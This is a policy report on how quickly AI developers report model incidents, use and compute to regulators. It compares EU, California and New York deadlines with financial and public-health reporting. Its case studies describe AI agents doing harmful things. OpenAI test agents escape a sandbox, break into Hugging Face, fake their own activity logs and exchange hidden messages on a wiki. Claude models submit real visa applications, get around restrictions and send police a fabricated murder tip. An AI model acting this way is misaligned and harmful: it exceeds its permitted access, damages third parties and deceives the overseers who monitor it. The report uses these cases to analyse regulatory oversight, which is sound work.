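# Near-real-time reporting of frontier AI use, incidents and computing power to regulators

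## What near-real-time reporting to an AI regulator would mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, sell access to them and use them in their own work. Regulators learn what the models do mainly from company disclosures, incident reports that arrive days or months after the event, and outside researchers. Under near-real-time reporting, a regulator would receive reports within minutes or hours, or data continuously. Financial supervisors have used fast reports for more than twenty years. Whether AI regulators could do the same, and whether it would help them, depends on what the companies would report, to whom, and what causes the current delays.

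Definitions of frontier AI vary, and the choice affects when a reporting duty can begin and which models it covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation and suggests starting with models trained using a very large amount of computing power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier systems simply as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A duty based on computing power can begin on the first day of training, whereas one based on danger must wait until somebody has assessed the model. However, a computing-power threshold will catch some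 harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### Use, incidents and computing power

A company could report usage, meaning how many requests people send to its models, from which industries and for what purposes. It could report incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm. Or it could report compute, the computing power used to train or run models, which engineers often measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Compute figures show how large an activity is but very little about its purpose.

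Use can also be external, by customers or the public, or internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, for instance to write code or run experiments. A regulator can learn about external deployment without the company's help, from sources such as user complaints, press coverage and academic tests. These sources don't cover internal deployment, so a report may be the only information the regulator has about it.

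Incidents are harder to define. Laws usually require reports of a "serious incident", but each law defines the term differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most official definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act, require harm to have happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harms. Other high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, which are events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. The paper found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the AI instruments of the countries it surveyed.

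Reports also differ in what triggers them. An event report follows a particular event, a periodic report is due on a set date whether or not anything has happened, and a continuous feed sends data all the time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, combines event reports on critical safety incidents with quarterly summaries on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper. As a model for a continuous feed, they point to nuclear power, where inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An event report depends on someone at the company recognising the event and deciding that it qualifies. A feed doesn't rely on that judgement, but the regulator must then find the important events in the data.

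Reporting to a regulator is separate from reporting to the public. In financial law, post-trade transparency means publishing the price and size of a trade to the market after the event, while transaction reporting means sending the details to a regulator that may never publish them. Proposals for AI often choose private reporting. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers tell the US government in confidence how far they have automated their own research. But *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that in other industries, conflicts between commercial interests and public safety have emerged where governments promised full confidentiality. One compromise is to send reports to the regulator quickly and publish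 them later, and financial regulators have tried several versions of this.

### Detection delay, filing delay and use delay

The time between an event and a regulator's response has three parts. Detection delay is the time from the event to its discovery, filing delay is the time from discovery to the report, and use delay is the time from the report to action by the regulator. Legal deadlines normally apply only to the filing delay.

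In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself through software tools) copies a company's customer records to an outside server on 1 March. Nobody notices until an engineer reads old logs on 10 April. The law gives the company 15 days to report the incident, and it files on 25 April. The agency's only analyst for such reports reaches this one on 25 May and orders the company to shut the agent off, 85 days after the records were copied. If the law instead required a report within 24 hours, the company would file on 11 April. The analyst would still need 30 days, so the order would come on 11 May, after 71 days. The stricter deadline would save 14 days, about a sixth of the total. No filing rule could shorten the first 40 days, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report.

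Real cases may not look like this one, but public health has measured the same three intervals. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 disease outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete a set of early actions, such as confirming the cause in a laboratory. The median detection took 6 days and the median response 8, while the median notification happened on the day of detection. The slowest detection took 157 days and the slowest notification 24. Officials did not choose the events at random, so the figures may not hold for outbreaks in general, but the typical event in this group had almost no reporting delay to cut.

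*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Notification was the step most often late, with 73% of notifications on time, compared with 85% of detections and 83% of responses. Part of the gap arises because the target allows one day for notification and seven for each of the other steps, and the median notification still came on the same day. A regulator has to measure all three delays to know which one to reduce.

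There are good reasons to worry that AI developers will detect incidents late or miss them. Developers run fast automated filters on a model's inputs and outputs, slower checks on the exchanges they flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Each layer finds things that the one before it missed, but an event that only the log review catches is already old by then. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents at generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Some harms are so spread out that the developer may never see them.

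Two events in 2026 illustrate this. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went to the police about a cyberattack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated murder tip, which became public only on 9 October. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two-month figure does not separate the time the company took to discover the tip from the time it then took to report it. The European Commission's draft reporting template asks for the date an incident began and the date it was detected, but does not formally define either.

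### The case for regulatory visibility

The argument that regulators need to see more is older than these incidents. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, named "regulatory visibility" as one of three building blocks for governing frontier AI, along with safety standards and ways of enforcing them. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its release, and that the capabilities then spread quickly to other developers. In their view, a regulator that cannot keep track of this will regulate the wrong things or write rules that backfire. They listed voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to get the information.

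Their example of compulsory reporting was the annual and quarterly reports that US securities law requires of companies, and they did not ask for anything faster. They added that firms might have to report accidents above a certain severity. They also warned that whatever the government collects may leak to hostile actors, and advised it to require only what is clearly necessary. A continuous feed is hard to reconcile with that advice, because it collects data before anyone knows whether the data is necessary.

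A year later, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a scheme that specified who would receive which information. Details of training runs, including compute, and statistics on use would go to government only. Safety test results, incidents and near misses would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. The scheme aimed to make risks more widely known, push companies towards safer practice and inform policy. It faces several obstacles: reports may be wrong, by accident or on purpose, the receiving agency may lack the people to act on them, and a legal duty to disclose safety tests may lead some companies to test less. The paper proposed a safe harbour, a rule that limits participants' liability, to address the fear of lawsuits. It left questions of timing open,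 including whether reports should follow the calendar or a threshold of risk, and whether government should receive them more often than everyone else.

Stein and colleagues focused on what happens after models are released rather than how companies build them. They argued that governments should link data on which businesses adopt the models, what people do with them, and incidents. Linking the data would show how common incidents are, since ten failures among a thousand users is a much higher rate than ten among a hundred million. The data they suggested requesting included the volume of requests by industry and region, minutes of downtime per month, and the number of requests a company refuses. Of these proposals, theirs came closest to a feed. They pointed to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives regular aggregated data from payment companies, as a possible template.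 They acknowledged that usage figures can reveal gaps in the market to competitors, and that requiring companies to report misuse gives them a reason to look for it less hard.

In June 2025 an expert group that California's governor had asked for advice recommended "adverse event reporting" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The practice is known from medicine and aviation. For AI, developers would have to report incidents and users could do so voluntarily. Its main advantage is that a regulator need not guess in advance what will go wrong. It is also comparatively cheap because the agency waits for reports instead of monitoring anyone continuously, which is an argument against a near-real-time feed. Even so, the group put the estimated cost of the US government's scheme for cyber incidents in the billions of dollars over ten years.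 It advised starting with a narrow set of harms, because schemes that ask for everything have been overwhelmed by reports. It also noted that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that firms must be equipped to detect an event before they can report it.

The laws that followed were modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed US state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had passed. All four of these proposals rest on principle and on comparisons with other industries. None tests whether reporting within an hour does more good than reporting within two weeks.

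### Why finance is the comparison

Financial regulators have run large near-real-time reporting schemes since 2002, when US bond dealers began reporting their trades under a system called TRACE. The schemes' deadlines range from minutes to a day, and economists and auditors have measured the results.

A bond is a tradable loan. A company or government borrows money and promises to repay it with interest, and whoever holds the bond can sell that promise to someone else. A dealer buys and sells securities on its own account and earns the difference between the two prices. Much bond trading takes place privately between dealers and their customers instead of on an exchange, so outsiders cannot see what anyone paid unless trades are reported. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a borrower's failure to repay. Two banks can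 sign one privately, and unless they report it, a supervisor may not know who would owe what to whom in a crisis. Effects on trading costs are often so small that economists state them in basis points, or hundredths of one percent.

Financial reporting is a limited comparison because both sides of a trade know that it has happened, when, and at what price, so detection delay is close to zero. Financial evidence is therefore useful for studying filing delay and use delay, but much less so for working out how to discover that an AI agent misbehaved last month. It is also more relevant to counts of use or compute than to incidents. Sending AI incidents through existing financial channels would not work well either. A borrowed channel keeps its original conditions for reporting, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* observes, so there may be no duty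 to report even a severe AI incident if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

Within that limit, four questions are worth asking about every financial scheme. The first is whether the data is right. A record that arrives in a minute is of little use if the two parties to a trade describe it differently, and AI companies could just as easily count "users" or "requests" inconsistently. The second is what may be delayed. A dealer who has just bought a very large block of bonds can lose money if the market learns of it before the dealer resells them, so the rules allow a deferral, which is permission to publish later than the normal deadline. A developer with an unrepaired security flaw would have a similar case for not disclosing it publicly, though a weaker one for not telling the regulator.

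Reporting may change the behaviour of those who report. Dealers might trade less or charge more once others can see their prices, and AI companies might similarly test less or ignore misuse. Faster reporting is also useful only if supervisors use the data. That requires hiring people who can interpret it and giving them the power to act, which is a much bigger task than setting up a database.

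## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the legal deadlines for reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The results differed because EU and Californian law define a reportable incident differently. Both laws set deadlines for reporting, but these had little to do with the difference.

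### What happened and who knew

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and use them to break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. The agents exploited flaws in an internal server, reached the internet, and used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the answers to the test. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with more safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

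OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the server to exchange messages with other agents, and also found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server crashed, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, tightened the controls, and told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

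Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. The company knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in a reconstruction. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

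OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models after a 19 July alert that agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company describes as separate activity. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. In the announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is true of the alert, but linking the activity to Hugging Face took evidence from both companies, and might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's infrastructure.

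Detection took nine days, counting from 11 July, and OpenAI went public a day later. A filing deadline could hardly have made that disclosure faster. Counting from the warnings in May and June, the delay was much longer, and OpenAI concedes that some of those warnings could have triggered an earlier response. There is less evidence about those months. OpenAI let two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

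### What the three laws require

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own.

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance on Article 73). Article 55 is the relevant duty here. It requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

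The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving the system, must lead directly or indirectly to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this.

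The specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay" come from a code of practice that companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code allows two days for a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, while the analysis of root causes can come later. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

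California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the law reserves that term for a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

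A developer has 15 days from discovery to report such an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Fines go up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

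New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

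| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
| Reportable event | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Same as California |
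| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
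| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Why the EU received a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Most of the definition clearly does not apply, since the agents did not kill or injure anyone and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the deception category is open to argument.

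The METR investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer's monitoring. This happened during a test, but SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking. Whether the law required a report therefore probably depends on whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. One could reasonably argue that a swarm of agents breaking into another company did. The Office of Emergency Services took a narrower view, with its spokesperson telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security breach.

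Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident to meet opposition to the bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one change limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. Without that condition, agents that escaped a test environment and hacked another company would clearly have counted.

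The EU's code of practice has no such condition for cyberattacks. It lists a serious cybersecurity breach as an event in its own right, with a five-day deadline. This probably explains why OpenAI, which had committed itself to the code, notified the AI Office. The threat of a fine was probably less important at that stage. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), 12 days after OpenAI went public. By 31 July the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026).

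The deadlines made little difference. If OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI published the basic facts on 21 July, before any of these dates. New York's law uses California's definition but requires a report within 72 hours of any qualifying incident. If it had been in force in July, and New York's officials had read the definition as California's did, they would still have received no report of this incident.

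An early public announcement does not fully replace a report. A regulator can demand an account of the chain of events and a list of corrective measures, and under the EU code it continues to receive updates. California got none of this through SB 53. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack after the company disclosed it, but the investigation did not depend on the reporting duty.

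### How a similar incident could escape EU law

The *Lawfare* article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one next time. The facts of the case and the text of the rules suggest several ways a future incident could fall outside the reporting requirement.

The most important limit is that Article 55's duties begin only once a company places a model on the market, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) points out. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype, but OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The code of practice treats versions of a model with different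 safeguards as the same model, so the GPT-5.6 in the test, which had reduced safeguards, would normally count as the commercial product. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, the breach could have been almost as bad, and the company would have had a much better argument that Article 55 did not apply.

Signatories of the code commit to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the code's opening principles say includes development before release. A signatory would therefore find it awkward to argue that an unreleased model did not concern the AI Office. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so the dispute would be over the company's promises rather than its legal duties. California and New York define a frontier model without regard to release, and both states' reporting forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal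 use. Their rules therefore cover unreleased models, but they require too much harm before an incident must be reported. The EU's threshold of harm is more suitable, although the Act may not apply to unreleased models.

Even the EU's five-day deadline may not apply to every cybersecurity breach. The code lists a deadline for such breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the code accepts that the Act's definition prevails where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that it must report a hack only if the hack also causes, for example, serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. That argument would be difficult to sustain in this incident, because Hugging Face lost private code and credentials, but easier if the agents had broken in and taken nothing.

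In another OpenAI incident, the company's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for about two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and later filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to TNW. It is also unclear which duty OpenAI filed it under. No deadline in the code obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended and causes no damage. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

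The wiki case shows that a company may file a report when the law does not clearly require one, at least when the story is already public and the regulator has just gained the power to fine the company. It also shows that the AI Office cannot rely much on such reports. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they spoke publicly, according to TNW, and the office depended on a company to report something that outsiders had found.

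### Proposals to change what counts

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026 (Kara, 2026). Under two of them, governments would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

Even the EU currently requires little reporting of near misses. Under the code of practice, a company has to include data on them only when it reports a serious incident, and only if they seem connected to that incident.

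The Hugging Face case illustrates what a wider duty might achieve. Suppose the law had treated the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server as a reportable near miss. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 8 July and a five-day deadline by 10 July, both before the agents first entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. The length of the deadline can therefore matter a great deal, once the law covers the right event. But the regulator would have had at most three days to understand the report and step in. OpenAI's own staff, who knew far more about the server, thought it safe to resume testing on 7 July. Reporting would also have depended on the company recognising the near miss, and it acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not yet grasp the significance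 of the agents' messages.

The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there could be too many. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board, according to Mission Local, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Companies run tests like ExploitGym to see whether models will try to break things, so a loosely worded duty could overwhelm a small agency with reports of attempts. California's expert group had warned against this when it advised starting with a narrow set of harms. The code of practice lets a company combine similar serious incidents in one report, which would help a little, but a narrower trigger would help more. If the law required a report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, it would have covered the Hugging Face breach without covering every failed attempt inside a test. However, it would not have produced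 the early warning of 5 July, because at that point the agents had compromised only OpenAI's own server.

Another risk of requiring companies to disclose safety tests is that some would test less, as Kolt and colleagues worried. SB 53's exemption for tests that deliberately provoke deception seems to reflect a similar concern. The concern is fair when a model stays inside a sealed environment, but much weaker once the model has broken into somebody else's servers, because the victim has an interest in what happened regardless of the test's purpose.

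GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither the EU nor California requires. The METR and Redwood investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it and to its limits. GovAI wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve, a sensible precaution when agents have tampered with their own logs. It also wants to make it easier to identify whose agent is responsible for an action. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and learned who was responsible on 20 July, so reliable attribution could have saved several days. But it might not have worked in this case, because any label attached to the agents would have had to remain identifiable while they used other people's leaked accounts and sent traffic through outside services.

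GovAI also proposes a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, and regulators would check that they carry them out and ensure that other companies learn the lessons. The Commission already expects some detail on repairs. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said of OpenAI's wiki report that such documents "are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about planned measures. But under the EU regime, developers have no general duty to share what they learned with competitors, who may be running similar tests on similar servers.

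California's law, SB 53, has been in force for less than a year, and there is a case for patience. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, examines how the state should put the law into practice. They warn that acting too early could lock in bad policy, while acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, because companies must disclose the safety practices they design and public bodies gain the means to check them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues see the law as a first step and say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list how to sort incident reports by importance among the early choices that will shape the system for years.

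This is a reasonable defence of a cautious law, but SB 53 was meant to generate evidence, and it did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident, one of the most informative AI failures of the law's first year. There is little sign of other reports either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish an anonymised summary until January 2027 at the earliest, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have had no incidents to report or have not reported them. The governor's office replied to critics that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, now says it wants SB 53 strengthened.

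Other critics think all three laws regulate too few actors. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang respond to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They argue that a computing-power threshold cannot account for agents, whose danger depends more on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they control. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download, usually cannot see how people use them. Matias and Zhang therefore want the whole supply chain to report, including the businesses that build and run agents. They add that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason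 to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

Their diagnosis is hard to dispute, but the remedy would cover far more organisations than the EU code does. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to between five and 15 companies, and they were already asking for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. A duty on everyone who runs such tools would cover many small firms with no security team. It would also require common standards for describing incidents, which Matias and Zhang say do not yet exist. Californian lawmakers faced a smaller version of this choice in 2025 and chose a narrower duty. They removed models below the computing-power threshold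 from the bill, and the final law only encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

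## Anthropic's late discoveries and the US federal reporting process

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal work. One model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder, and another had filed visa applications with the US State Department. Neither did much harm, but Anthropic had taken more than two months to notice the tip, and no federal law clearly required the company to tell anyone. Within days the US government began building a process for reporting such incidents.

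### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request. It considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September.

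The visa applications came from a test in which the model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when the episode came to light.

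The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July it was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

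Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That describes the visa applications well but fits the tip less well, because the model seems to have met no restriction there. The people who wrote the test had not thought of tip forms.

### Detection took longer than filing

The two-month delay that Philadelphia police criticised covered both discovery and reporting, but other dates let us separate the two. Hoefer said Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the company told the police on Wednesday 7 October. The whole interval was therefore 81 days. If "late September" means 21 to 30 September, discovery took 65 to 74 days and reporting took another 7 to 16 days.

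| | If detected on 21 September | If detected on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 65 days | 74 days |
| Filing delay | 16 days | 7 days |
| Total | 81 days | 81 days |
| Total if Anthropic had filed within 72 hours | 68 days | 77 days |

Detection took between 80% and 91% of the total time, and filing took the rest. A 72-hour filing deadline would have brought the reports forward by 4 to 13 days. Even if Anthropic had called the police within an hour of detection, the police would have heard more than nine weeks after the event.

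The police received the tip on 18 July, as soon as the model sent it. They had no sign that a machine had written it, so it sat among the spam until Anthropic told them where to look. A regulator with a live feed of everything Anthropic's test models did would have been in much the same position.

Slow detection also lets a fault recur. The first visa application was submitted in May and the other 19 in August. If Anthropic had noticed the first and corrected the test, the others would probably not have been submitted.

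In other cases, companies were slow to report incidents they had already discovered. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. A 72-hour deadline would have brought that report forward by nearly four weeks. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

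So a filing deadline has some value, but it would have done little about the tip. To address the larger delay, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### The accord and the task force

The federal response is based on an agreement that predates Anthropic's disclosure. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the administration also uses the term for today's advanced systems. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal and external reviews. The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, as reported in Scripps News' *Trump says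 top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump has called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force told AI developers to immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any damage, according to Hoefer. Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

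The demand had no statute behind it to define what must be reported or when the deadline starts, though "immediately" sounds stricter than the 72 hours or 15 days in the state laws. If the deadline runs from discovery, Anthropic could have complied fully and the police would still not have heard until late September.

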